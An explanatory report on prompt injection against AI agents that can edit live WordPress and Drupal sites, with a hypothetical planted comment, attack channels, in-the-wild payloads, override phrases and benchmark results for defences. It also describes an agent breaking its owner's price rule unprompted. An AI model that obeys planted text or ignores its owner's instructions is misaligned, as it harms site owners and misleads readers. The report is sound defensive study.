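# Prompt injection and ignored instructions in AI agents that can edit live websites

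## How an AI agent comes to edit a live website

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads text, chooses a tool, sees the result and chooses again until the task is complete. A tool is an operation that software offers the agent, such as "update this post" or "approve this comment". Since 2025, the makers of website software have offered agents such tools. An agent with these tools has write access, meaning it can change the site's content, whereas an assistant without them can only suggest wording for a person to paste in.

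Two kinds of failure can make that access harmful to the site's owner. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text that redirects the agent. The agent can also break a rule the owner gave it without any attacker being involved. How either failure reaches the public depends on what the agent is editing.

### What a content management system holds

A content management system (CMS) is software, such as WordPress or Drupal, for storing and editing a site's pages, comments, media, users and settings. When a visitor opens a page, the CMS fetches the stored text, puts it into the site's template and sends the result to the browser. Editing a page therefore means changing the stored text, and later visitors get the new version.

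Most of what follows is about WordPress because it runs more than 43% of all websites. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) attributes that figure to Automattic, the company behind the commercial host WordPress.com. WordPress itself is free software that anyone can run on their own server.

A CMS holds more than most visitors would guess. *WordPress MCP tools* (bethurban, 2026) lists what an agent can reach on WordPress VIP, a hosting service: posts and pages, comments, categories and tags, navigation menus, the media library, contact forms and their submissions, page templates with their headers and footers, and some site settings. On a network of several sites, an agent can also reach themes and user accounts.

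A post normally starts as a draft, which the public cannot see until it is published. After that, saving an edit replaces the public text immediately, so an agent whose job is to correct published posts makes all its changes directly to public text. Much else in bethurban's catalogue also takes effect at once. For example, setting a comment's status to "approve" publishes it, and a changed menu item is immediately visible to every visitor.

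What an account can do depends on its role, a named set of permissions. A Contributor can write drafts but not publish them. An Author can edit their own posts but not other people's. An Editor can edit and publish anyone's posts and moderate comments, but only an Administrator can change the site's settings.

WordPress also has two ways to recover from mistakes. It keeps earlier versions of a post's text as revisions, which a user can compare and restore. *WordPress 7.0 Is Here* (2026), WordPress.com's announcement of that release, lists "visual revisions" among its features. WordPress also moves deleted posts to a trash folder, where they stay for 30 days. Neither method covers everything, and deleting a category, tag or menu is permanent because these have no trash.

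### One turn of the loop

A hypothetical small magazine covers one town and runs on WordPress. Its owner has given an agent an Editor account. Each morning the agent approves or holds the comments readers left overnight and corrects mistakes in published posts. The owner wrote its standing instructions in a page of plain English, including a rule that it must never change a price without asking her.

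The model can reach the magazine's site only through a program called the client, which runs the model and holds the login. Claude Desktop, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one such program. In the morning the client combines the standing instructions, the day's request and a description of the available tools into one text and gives it to the model. If the model's output, which is also text, contains a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, the client sends the call to the site under the agent's account. The site carries out the operation and returns a result, in this case the waiting comments. The client adds the result to the text and runs the model again, which may now output a call to approve the first comment.

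The loop that connects an AI agent to a live website takes only a few lines in the sample code from *WordPress.com MCP server for AI agents and assistants*, a page by Composio, which sells such connections. If the model's response contains a tool call, the program executes the call and returns the output to the model as its next input. When a response contains no call, the loop ends and the program prints the answer.

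The client and the site need a shared protocol for this, and most now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing which tools a service offers an agent and how to call them. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation.

In WordPress, the tools come from the Abilities API, a registry of things the site can do. *Meet Abilities, WordPress’ New Functional Core* (2025), a post on the project's development blog, Make WordPress, describes how plugin authors previously had to connect their functions by hand to each system that might call them. Now they register an "ability" once. Each ability has a unique name, a typed description of its input and output, a function that carries it out, and a permission callback, which checks whether the current user may run it (*From Abilities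 to AI Agents*, WordPress Developer Blog).

A separate plugin, the MCP Adapter, translates abilities into MCP tools. By default, it gives the agent three tools, which list the site's abilities, look up an ability's details, and execute an ability. In the tutorial's example, the user asks Claude to get the site's information. Claude calls the listing tool, finds an ability named "core/get-site-info", calls the execution tool with that name, and uses the result to write its answer.

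TecnoAndroid's *WordPress MCP Adapter apre le funzioni del CMS agli agenti AI* lists the conditions a call must meet before anything happens on the site: the ability must exist and be open to MCP, the server must accept the request, the client must authenticate where the server requires it, the current user must pass the permission check, and the arguments must fit the ability's description of its input. The site's own software checks these conditions whatever the model has written, and the checks concern the account and the form of the request.

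### Four routes to write access

The magazine's owner could have connected her agent in several ways, and they differ in how much the agent can reach.

The simplest way to let an agent edit a site is through the host's own MCP server. On WordPress.com, the owner turns on MCP in her account settings, chooses which operations to allow, and approves the client on a sign-in screen. The approval uses OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password.

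An owner who runs WordPress on her own server can install a plugin to connect an agent, usually the MCP Adapter. According to the plugin's WordPress.org directory page, *MCP Adapter*, an agent can call only abilities that someone has marked public, and the client has to authenticate as a WordPress user. Over the internet, it commonly does so with an application password, a separate password that WordPress issues for one program. Other plugins run the agent inside the CMS itself. For example, agents in Drupal's AI Agents module can change the site's structure on request, such as by adding a content type or a field.

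A browser agent can edit a site without any special integration with the CMS. It opens the admin pages as a person would, reads the screen and clicks the buttons. No separate list of permitted operations applies, so the agent can do anything the account's role allows. It also reads everything else on the screen, which on a moderation page includes text from strangers.

A coding agent with the hosting account's credentials has the widest access. It can edit theme files, run commands on the server and change the database directly. WordPress's roles offer little protection against such an agent, because anyone who can run commands on the server already controls the site. WordPress also doesn't save a revision when the agent rewrites a theme file.

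Products are starting to merge these routes. In November 2026, WP Engine (2026), a large WordPress host, announced a test version of Coworker, an assistant that combines site administration, hosting management and WordPress's command-line tools in one conversation. This is convenient for site owners, but it makes it harder to tell what the agent can change from the role on its CMS account.

### From reading to writing, 2025 to 2026

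WordPress.com moved first, opening an MCP server in October 2025 that let agents look up traffic figures or find neglected posts but not change anything. It added OAuth sign-in in January 2026 and an official connector for Claude, still read-only, in February. On 20 March 2026, it added 19 write operations for posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media.

According to PPC Land, an agent can, for example, publish a draft, mark a particular author's comments as spam, or trash every post that has been a draft for longer than a set period. WordPress.com's rules require the agent to ask for confirmation before it makes a change.

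The range of abilities has widened since March. Anthropic's Claude directory entry for the connector, *WordPress.com*, advertises more than 60 abilities and extends them to sites hosted elsewhere that connect through certain paid versions of Jetpack, an Automattic plugin. The figure does not separate reading from writing, so it gives little indication of how far the original 19 have grown. *WordPress MCP*, documentation from another connector company, Scalekit, lists site settings among the things an agent can manage through the server.

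Developers of the free WordPress software have been much more cautious. Version 6.9, released in late 2025, introduced the Abilities API with three read-only abilities, which return facts about the site, the current user and the technical environment. Version 7.0 followed on 20 May 2026 with the AI Client, which lets plugins send prompts to outside models. *WordPress 7.0 ships the AI Client* (2026), a guide for plugin developers, explains that the AI Client lets WordPress call AI services, while abilities and the MCP Adapter let agents call WordPress.

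In July 2026, the WordPress core developers proposed three more read abilities for version 7.1, with abilities for managing content, users and settings to come later (Make WordPress, *Merge Proposal*, 2026). By September, TIC's en la Web's *WordPress AI 1.3.0 te vende prudencia con un interruptor* (2026) reported that the project's AI team was aiming to add write abilities for creating, updating and deleting content in version 7.2.

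WordPress 7.2, due on 8 December 2026, adds abilities for querying content, querying users and getting settings, all of which are read-only, according to WP Trend Watcher's *WordPress 7.2 Release Planning and Gutenberg 24.5 Updates* (2026). Abilities that can edit a site are unlikely to be added before the release, because only bug fixes could still go in by 2 December, according to TecAdmin's *WordPress 7.2* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *WordPress 7.2 Arrives Dec. 8* reports that the core software does not contain an MCP server yet either.

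The next target is WordPress 7.3, in 2027. A plan that the AI team published on 28 October would add MCP, a useful set of abilities and OAuth to the core software. In *WordPress 7.3 Agentic Web Plan*, Dubey (2026) stresses that this is a proposal, and that inclusion depends on technical readiness, security and the usual reviews.

Agents can still write to self-hosted sites today, because plugins can register their own write abilities and the MCP Adapter will make them available to agents. The adapter already had over 40,000 installations when it entered the official plugin directory in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *WordPress Releases Canonical MCP Adapter Plugin*. What an agent can do to a self-hosted site therefore depends on which plugins the owner has installed and how carefully their developers wrote the permission checks. Some MCP plugins have had serious flaws.

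### Two failures, one kind of call

Prompt injection is possible because the client combines everything the language model reads into one continuous sequence of text. This sequence contains the owner's instructions, the request, the tool descriptions and every result the site has returned, including the full text of every comment the agent has fetched. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the owner's part more weight than the rest. But that is a learned tendency, and no mechanism in the model prevents it from treating a sentence in a comment as an instruction.

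Database software once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It has to read the comment to judge it, and it processes the comment in the same way as its instructions.

The Make WordPress proposal puts protection against prompt injection out of scope for the abilities it describes. They return stored text unchanged, and agents must treat that text "as tool output, not instructions to follow." This leaves the model and its client to handle injection attempts. That division is defensible, because a CMS that tried to strip suspicious sentences from its own content would damage legitimate articles about prompt injection and would probably miss well-disguised attacks.

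Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, as a visitor to a website's chatbot can, and indirect when the text is in material the model processes, such as a planted comment. An ignored instruction, the other failure this report covers, is a rule that the agent was given and broke with no attacker involved. A successful injection often breaks one of the owner's rules too, so the two failures are distinguished by whether somebody set out to cause them. Ordinary errors are a separate category, since an agent that misreads a date and writes down the wrong day may not have broken any rule.

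Suppose one of the magazine's published posts gives the price of a summer fair ticket as £12. The owner tells the agent that the price has gone up, and the agent changes the figure to £15, as it should.

Now suppose she has said nothing, but someone who wants to put people off the fair has left a comment overnight. Writing as if from the magazine's management, the commenter orders the agent to correct the price to £15. The agent does so, which makes this a successful prompt injection.

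An agent can also ignore its instructions when there is no attacker. For example, a reader might mention in good faith that she paid £15 at the gate, and the agent might update the post even though its instructions forbid it to change a price without asking. The new price may be right, but the agent has still ignored an instruction, and the next reader may be mistaken.

In all three cases the client can send exactly the same call to update the same post with the same new text from the same Editor account. The call rightly passes every check, since the login is valid, an Editor may edit published posts, and the arguments fit the required form. None of these checks tests the reason for the change. *WordPress 7.0 ships the AI Client* notes that a permission callback cannot distinguish an administrator working in the editor from an agent calling over MCP, so it also cannot distinguish an agent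 following its owner's instructions from one following a stranger's. The site's history can show that the agent's account changed the price and when, but to find out why, the owner would need the client's record of what the model had read that morning, if the client kept one.

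## How outsiders' text reaches the agent

The commenter got the magazine's ticket price changed to £15 by writing text where the agent would read it, without needing a password or exploiting a flaw in WordPress. Text the agent reads is untrusted if someone other than the agent's owner could have written it, and on a working website this includes most of what the agent handles. The table lists the main channels for untrusted text on a WordPress site.

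| Who can write it | Text | When the agent reads it | Would a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Comments | While moderating, before publication | The public, after approval |
| Anyone | Contact form entries | When sorting or answering enquiries | Staff who open the entry |
| Anyone | Messages to the site's chatbot | When reviewing past conversations | Staff who open the conversation |
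| Anyone | Server logs | When looking for the cause of a fault | An administrator who opens the log |
| Customers, or anyone | Product reviews | While moderating, or when reading the product page | The public |
| Registered users | Profile names and biographies | When listing or managing users | The public, on sites that show profiles |
| Contributors and Authors | Drafts and notes on drafts | When proofreading or preparing to publish | Editors, though not always the hidden markup |
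| Authors | Titles, captions and descriptions of media files | When choosing or describing images | The public sees captions, but few people open the descriptions |
| Owners of other sites | Web pages | When checking a link or a fact | Visitors to that site, unless the text is invisible |
| Suppliers | Tool descriptions and plugin text | At the start of a session, or when using the tool | Hardly anyone |

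The last column matters because a person who notices an odd comment can delete it or warn the owner, while an odd line in a server log may go unnoticed for months.

### A planted comment in the morning queue

Moderation puts every new comment in front of the agent. The planted comment about the fair would travel like this:

1. Late in the evening, somebody fills in the comment form under the post about the summer fair. The comment opens with a friendly remark about last year's fair. Its second paragraph, written as if by the magazine's management, tells whoever runs the site that the ticket price is out of date and gives a new one.
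2. WordPress saves the comment and holds it for moderation, so the public cannot see it. The spam filter lets it through because it contains no links and none of the usual spam phrases.
3. In the morning, the agent fetches the waiting comments. The site returns all nine, each with its text, the name its writer chose and the number of the post it belongs to.
4. If the model treats the second paragraph as part of a reader's comment, its next call approves or holds that comment and the attack has failed. If the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, its next calls fetch the post about the fair and save it with the new price.
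5. The agent works through the rest of the queue and sends the owner a summary: eight comments approved, one held, one price corrected.

The commenter did not need to know which CMS the magazine uses or what its tools are called. The commenter stated an aim in ordinary English, and the model supplied the tool's name, the post's number and the new wording. Older attacks on websites usually require more precision, because a malformed database command fails.

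Holding comments for moderation protects readers from spam, but it doesn't protect the agent here, because the agent's job is to read the held comments. The owner may never read the planted comment herself, since she gave the agent this job so that she wouldn't have to, and "one price corrected" looks like the agent's normal work.

The agent also receives all nine comments in a single batch, so an attacker can use a paragraph planted in one comment to try to change how the agent treats another, for instance by asking it to approve an advertisement further down the queue. The planted comment stays in the database after that morning, and the agent may read it again if the owner later asks for a summary of what readers thought of the fair.

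### Forms, reviews and chatbots

The number of these channels an agent reads depends on the tools its owner has installed, and that number is growing. AI Engine is a WordPress plugin that provides chatbots for visitors and an MCP server for agents. It has 100,000 installations, according to *AI Engine*, a page by the security company Patchstack. The plugin's directory page, also called *AI Engine*, says agents can use it to moderate comments, edit posts, install plugins and run database queries.

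According to the developer's release notes (Meow Apps, 2026), version 3.9.0, released on 2 November 2026, let agents read form entries, the error log and Site Health, which is WordPress's report on its own technical condition. Version 3.9.3, released eight days later, also let them read the chatbot's conversations with visitors. When a site owner asks her agent what people wanted to know yesterday, the agent now reads whatever strangers typed.

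Product reviews can also reach a model through website chatbots, many of which get their information about a business by copying text from its pages. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, seven made for WordPress and ten that work on any site. They found traces of these plugins in the page code of 10,417 sites in an August 2024 archive of the public web. By April 2025 the count had reached 17,474. When the researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

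The researchers then installed each plugin on a test site and examined how it passed information to the model. Fifteen of the 17 could scrape a site's pages, and their scrapers also collected text written by third parties. A shop's description of a water bottle and a stranger's review of it were stored together as background knowledge. Seven plugins gave the model this material under the marker reserved for the owner's instructions. Most of the plugins also left the scraped text out of their logs, so an owner who noticed strange answers would have had trouble finding the review that caused them.

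Kaya and colleagues checked whether live sites were exposed, without attacking any of them. They randomly chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 accepted reviews or comments and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. At those 13 shops, strangers could already put text into the chatbot's context. The true share among the plugin's customers is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. The share could be higher or lower among shops using other plugins.

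The study also found that visitors to some sites could skip the review and write to the model under a false identity. Eight plugins, on about 8,000 sites, sent the conversation history from the visitor's browser with each new message and never checked whether the visitor had altered it. In seven of the eight, a visitor could add a forged message marked as the owner's. On live chatbots, such messages raised the researchers' success rate in extracting hidden instructions from 1% to 56%. AI Engine's developer closed an opening of this general kind in July 2026. Version 3.6.3 stopped the public chat and form endpoints from trusting instructions and messages supplied by a visitor's browser, according to AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026).

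A chatbot that can only answer questions might mislead a customer, but it cannot rewrite a page. Agents with write access read the same pages, so the mixing of texts matters for them too. For example, AI Engine has let an agent check a page as visitors see it since version 3.9.0, and on a shop's product page that view includes the reviews.

### The error log

Visitors can put text into a website's server log, which few owners would expect. WordPress runs on the programming language PHP, and PHP code can record a line in an error log when something goes wrong. That line often quotes the value that caused the problem. If the value came from a visitor's request, the log will contain text the visitor chose.

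A flaw in AI Engine made this a working route to a model. The WordPress security company Wordfence lists the flaw as CVE-2026-96561 in its vulnerability record *AI Engine* (2026), with a publication date of 30 September 2026 and a severity of 7.2 out of 10. It affected versions up to 3.8.0, and Wordfence credits the discovery to a researcher called whale120.

The entry's title describes how the attack works. A visitor who has not logged in sends a request with their own text in a parameter named "model_", and the text is written to the PHP error log. When the plugin's Advisor, an AI feature, reads the log, the text acts as an indirect prompt injection. Wordfence classes the flaw as stored cross-site scripting (stored XSS), in which script saved on a site runs in the browser of whoever later views it. The Advisor's answer therefore presumably carried script into the administration screen of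 the person who had asked for advice. *SA-CONTRIB-2025-119* (2025) describes a related flaw in Drupal's AI module, in which injections in user-generated content led to script injection.

This attacker needed no account, and the site did not need to accept comments. The text never entered a moderation queue, so no spam filter or moderator could stop it. Programmers have long known that visitors can put text into logs, and they guard against it where a log viewer might run that text as code. A language model adds a new danger because plain English in a log can affect it.

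Other products routinely send logs to models. *MAAT SRE Log Monitor*, a WordPress plugin, scans the error log every hour. When it finds a serious error, it sends the data to an analysis service built on Google's Gemini model and emails the owner a diagnosis with step-by-step repair instructions. *AI Watchdog Analyst* does a similar job for Drupal's database log. Neither product's description mentions editing the site, but a false diagnosis could still do damage if the owner followed the instructions or pasted them into an agent with write access.

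### People with accounts

Many sites let anyone register, and a new user can usually fill in a display name and a short biography. An agent reads this text when it lists the site's users, for example to find inactive accounts. Few owners read every biography, and if the site doesn't display profiles, visitors can't report a suspicious one.

Junior authors can submit longer text. Suppose the magazine's freelancers have Contributor accounts, which do not let them publish, and the owner asks her agent to proofread their drafts. The agent has an Editor's permissions, so an injection in a draft could get it to publish that draft or alter somebody else's post. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to use its own authority on their behalf.

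A human editor might not catch the injection, because a stored post contains more than its preview shows. WordPress keeps layout settings and other markup in the same text as the article. In June 2026, the AI Engine plugin added an option to give the agent a post's prose without the layout settings, described in its changelog as a way to shorten the text the model has to process. Without this option, the agent receives the settings too. In July, the plugin's comment-reading tool also began to cover Notes, the remarks that colleagues attach to a draft in WordPress 6.9 and later.

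Photographs can also carry text into the site. Cameras and editing programs store titles and captions inside image files, and WordPress can copy them into the media library on upload. A freelancer's picture of the town hall could therefore add a sentence that nobody at the magazine typed or read. Meow Apps reports that version 3.9.6 of AI Engine, released on 25 November 2026, stopped using such embedded data for files that the plugin itself adds to the library. The change does not affect other uploads, because they do not pass through AI Engine.

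Until version 3.8.7, released in October 2026, a flaw gave junior authors more control than an injection would, by letting a Contributor take over a live chatbot through WordPress's preview of embedded content. The same release stopped a shortcode, a short tag that WordPress expands into a feature, from replacing a live chatbot's prompt when it came from outside a post's content. Someone who can replace the prompt doesn't have to compete with the owner's instructions, because the replacement removes them.

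### Suppliers

The tool descriptions that the model receives at the start of a session come from the tools' suppliers. Each description covers what the tool does and when to use it, so the model is supposed to follow it. The owner may see the tool's name on a settings page but has little reason to look up the full description, which a later update can change.

With AI Engine, the model can receive text from many suppliers. The plugin's directory page says that other plugins add their own tools to its MCP system, including one for search rankings and one for social media. AI Engine can also connect its chatbots to services outside WordPress through external MCP servers. Each added service supplies its own descriptions, and the model reads the results its tools return.

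A dishonest plugin developer would gain little from prompt injection, because a plugin's code already runs on the server and can change the database directly. The company behind an external MCP server has no code on the magazine's server and no login to the site, but its text reaches a model whose client may have a login. That company, or someone who has broken into its systems, could gain access to the site through a few sentences in a tool description.

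### Injections on the open web

An agent also reads other people's websites. The magazine's agent might open a link in a comment to check whether it leads to spam, or visit a band's home page to check a concert date. The owner of either page can change it at any time, and can include text that the agent receives but human visitors don't see.

Google and the security company Forcepoint have both looked for injections on public pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google searched a repository of two to three billion crawled pages a month, which included blogs, forums and comment sections but excluded social media. Some injections were harmless, such as a request that AI agents "Tweet like a bird." Others were meant to manipulate search results, obtain secret keys or make the agent delete files. Google repeated the scan on successive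 versions of a public web archive and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That is a relative increase, and Help Net Security does not give the number of pages behind it. It shows that the practice is spreading, but a site owner cannot use it to estimate how often her agent will encounter an injection. A crawl also covers only public content, so the count leaves out the channels closest to a CMS agent, such as comments held for moderation, form entries, drafts and error logs.

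Forcepoint's researchers searched for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten texts they published. One claimed that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another asked the agent to credit a named consultant and recommend his services. Others tried to obtain secret keys, tried to make a coding agent delete files, or gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. The article lists agents that review pages for moderation among those at risk. A search for stock phrases would miss a polite paragraph like the one about the ticket price.

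People who plant these texts hide them from human readers by shrinking the letters to a single pixel, making them almost transparent, or putting the text in page metadata and code comments. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

By July 2026, the security company Zscaler had documented two campaigns aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings so that agents would find them. One page posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Zscaler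 tested the pages on its own agent using 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The test shows that the text could work, but not that anybody outside the laboratory lost money.

Google and Forcepoint found planted text on the open web, and Zscaler showed in a sandbox that some models act on it, but the reports of their work describe no confirmed case in which planted text made a CMS agent change a live site. The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because agents have had write access through WordPress.com only since March 2026, and because an owner could easily mistake a successful attack for the agent's own error.

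Attackers are interested in the software that connects agents to websites. Wordfence's *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* records two blocked attacks within 24 hours on an older flaw in the plugin, which exposed sensitive information to visitors without a login and let them gain higher permissions. Those attacks targeted a fault in the plugin's access control and did not depend on a model reading the site's text.

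## How well models resist injected instructions

The planted comment about the summer fair does damage only if the model treats it as an instruction. Researchers measure how often this happens with the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in a test that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted. As of late 2026, current models ignore almost every crude injection. They do much worse against an attacker who revises the text after each failure, so a low rate is weak evidence of resistance unless the attacker in the test tried hard.

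### Ranking and marking

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's rules come first, then the rules of whoever set up the agent, then the user's request. Comments, web pages and other text that the agent reads through a tool have no authority.

To teach this ranking, developers train the model on documents containing orders that conflict with the request, and reward it for following the request. For example, a moderation agent might be given a comment that demands a price change, and rewarded for approving or holding the comment without changing the price. After enough examples, the model tends to ignore such orders in new comments too.

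The ranking must still let a model follow a document's instructions when the user asks it to. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but only content if the user asked for a summary. The same difficulty arises whenever the magazine's owner tells the agent to make the corrections a colleague has listed in the notes on a draft. The model has to judge what she meant, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

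Only the model's developer can do this training, but whoever builds the client can mark the untrusted text. In spotlighting, the client puts delimiters around that text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside them. In sandwich prompting, it repeats the owner's request after the untrusted text, so the request is the last thing the model reads. Both methods take little work, but they still rely on the model to act on the marks.

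### Filters and classifiers

A filter removes injections before the main model reads the text. A filter that deleted every instruction would also delete legitimate ones, such as "book early" in a post about a fair. An early version of the filter in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) worked in much this way. It stopped every attack in one benchmark but also removed a good deal of legitimate text. The finished version, DataFilter, therefore reads the user's request alongside the untrusted text and deletes only the instructions unrelated to that request.

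The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a filter that outputs a text without the instructions inserted into it. They started with about 19,000 public examples, each pairing an instruction with a piece of text, and made three corrupted copies of each by inserting an instruction from another example. The inserted instruction stood alone in one copy, followed a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions" in another, and followed a fake answer that made the original task look finished in the third. They put the insertion at the start of the text in a fifth of cases, at the end in another fifth, and at a random point in the rest. They also trained the filter on the clean originals so that it would learn to copy harmless text unchanged.

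A classifier only estimates the probability that a text contains an injection, and the client blocks the text if the estimate is too high. Many classifiers have learned to recognise little beyond the phrases attackers use most. Wang and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, on attacks against OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the attacks opened with a demand to ignore all previous instructions, PromptGuard cut their success rate from 38.6% to 0.1%. When they made their demands in plain sentences, as the comment about the ticket price does, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%.

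The table shows their results on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent 97 office tasks and inserts instructions into the output of its tools. An attack succeeds if the agent makes the harmful tool call. AgentDojo and WASP, a similar benchmark for web agents, are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the middle columns is still useful. PromptArmor, one of the defences listed, uses a large model to find the injected text and then deletes that text.

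| Defence | Strongest fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 100% | 81.4% |
| Spotlighting | 32.1% | 99% | 77.3% |
| Sandwich prompting | 21.8% | 95% | 82.5% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 94% | 71.1% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 93% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 83% | 79.4% |

DataFilter did very well against fixed attacks and added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent to each task. It performs poorly when the trusted request is very long, so a client that sends a page of standing instructions with every request would have to give the filter only the request itself.

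Filters can cause a CMS agent to delete legitimate text, a problem the benchmark does not measure. If the agent corrects a post by rewriting its whole text, it works from the filtered version, so any sentence the filter wrongly removed will disappear from the public page. Filters therefore suit comments and form entries better than posts the agent will save again.

### Attackers who revise their text

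*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly to beat a particular defence. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

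In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly generates a text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. In one variant, a language model rewrites the most successful texts so far. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained on simulated injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four classifiers, including Google's Model Armor protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. In a subset of the tests, the human competitors together succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

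The winning texts show why the defences failed. Sandwich prompting reminds the model of the user's task, so one text presented its instruction as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do that task. Another text got past a classifier by claiming that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. That reads like an ordinary office memo, and a classifier strict enough to block it would also block many real memos.

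The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the owner's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, the text the agent read must have caused them. Attackers succeeded 95% of the time by adding a sentence that told any system that was only summarising to ignore the other injected instructions. Chang and colleagues call such attacks conditional and warn that tests that replace the user's task may miss them.

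The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see the result of each attempt, in some cases including the classifier's confidence score. A stranger commenting on the magazine's site gets no such feedback, but can install the same free plugin on a private site, pay for access to the same model, test attacks for a week and post only the text that worked best. The magazine's public pages would then show whether the price had changed. This attacker would know less than the researchers did, since the owner's standing instructions are private, but considerably more than AgentDojo's fixed attacks allow for.

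Wang and colleagues responded by running the same kind of adaptive search against their own filter, DataFilter. The attack succeeded 83% of the time, the lowest rate of any defence they compared, but they concede that it still breaks the filter. They argue for using DataFilter anyway because an attacker with full knowledge of the system is an "unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario", and most injections will be cruder. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider classifiers useful against opportunists. This is a fair argument for a filter that is cheap to run, provided the site owner does not rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

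### Results for the models of 2026

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major provider offered a model robust to injection, partly because providers compete on how well their models complete tasks. Anthropic has since reported large improvements, although its published figures measure several different things.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, on browser use by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each test environment. Of these attacks, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded against the model with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Because these percentages count individual attacks, the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded could be much higher.

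The next model, Opus 4.6, resisted injected instructions much better in one setting than in another, according to figures that VentureBeat, a technology news site, took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, its report on tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. An agent that clicks through WordPress's admin pages also works through a graphical interface, so the coding result offers its owner little reassurance.

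Opus 5 followed in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the newer model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. It also says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. So if Opus 5.5 mistakes a malicious injection for the owner's request, it is less likely to refuse than earlier models were.

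The cheaper models have improved as well. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported the release of Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. A month later, outside researchers included that model in a test, and the results were less favorable.

In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. They built 576 cases, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as stealing data or changing a security setting. They counted an attack as successful only if records of the test environment from before and after the run showed that it had achieved its goal. The attacker had up to three attempts per case. The researchers' attack program, also called Conartist, used the agent's record to revise its approach during and after each attempt.

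| Model | Single direct instruction | Fixed attack in several steps | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 17.2% |

All four models ignored the direct instruction in every case, which is progress. Conartist was more effective because it planted a false fact before giving any instruction. In one trial, an agent refused to run a script that deleted files. After the researchers added a fake error to the application's log and described the script in a help file as the necessary repair, the agent ran it.

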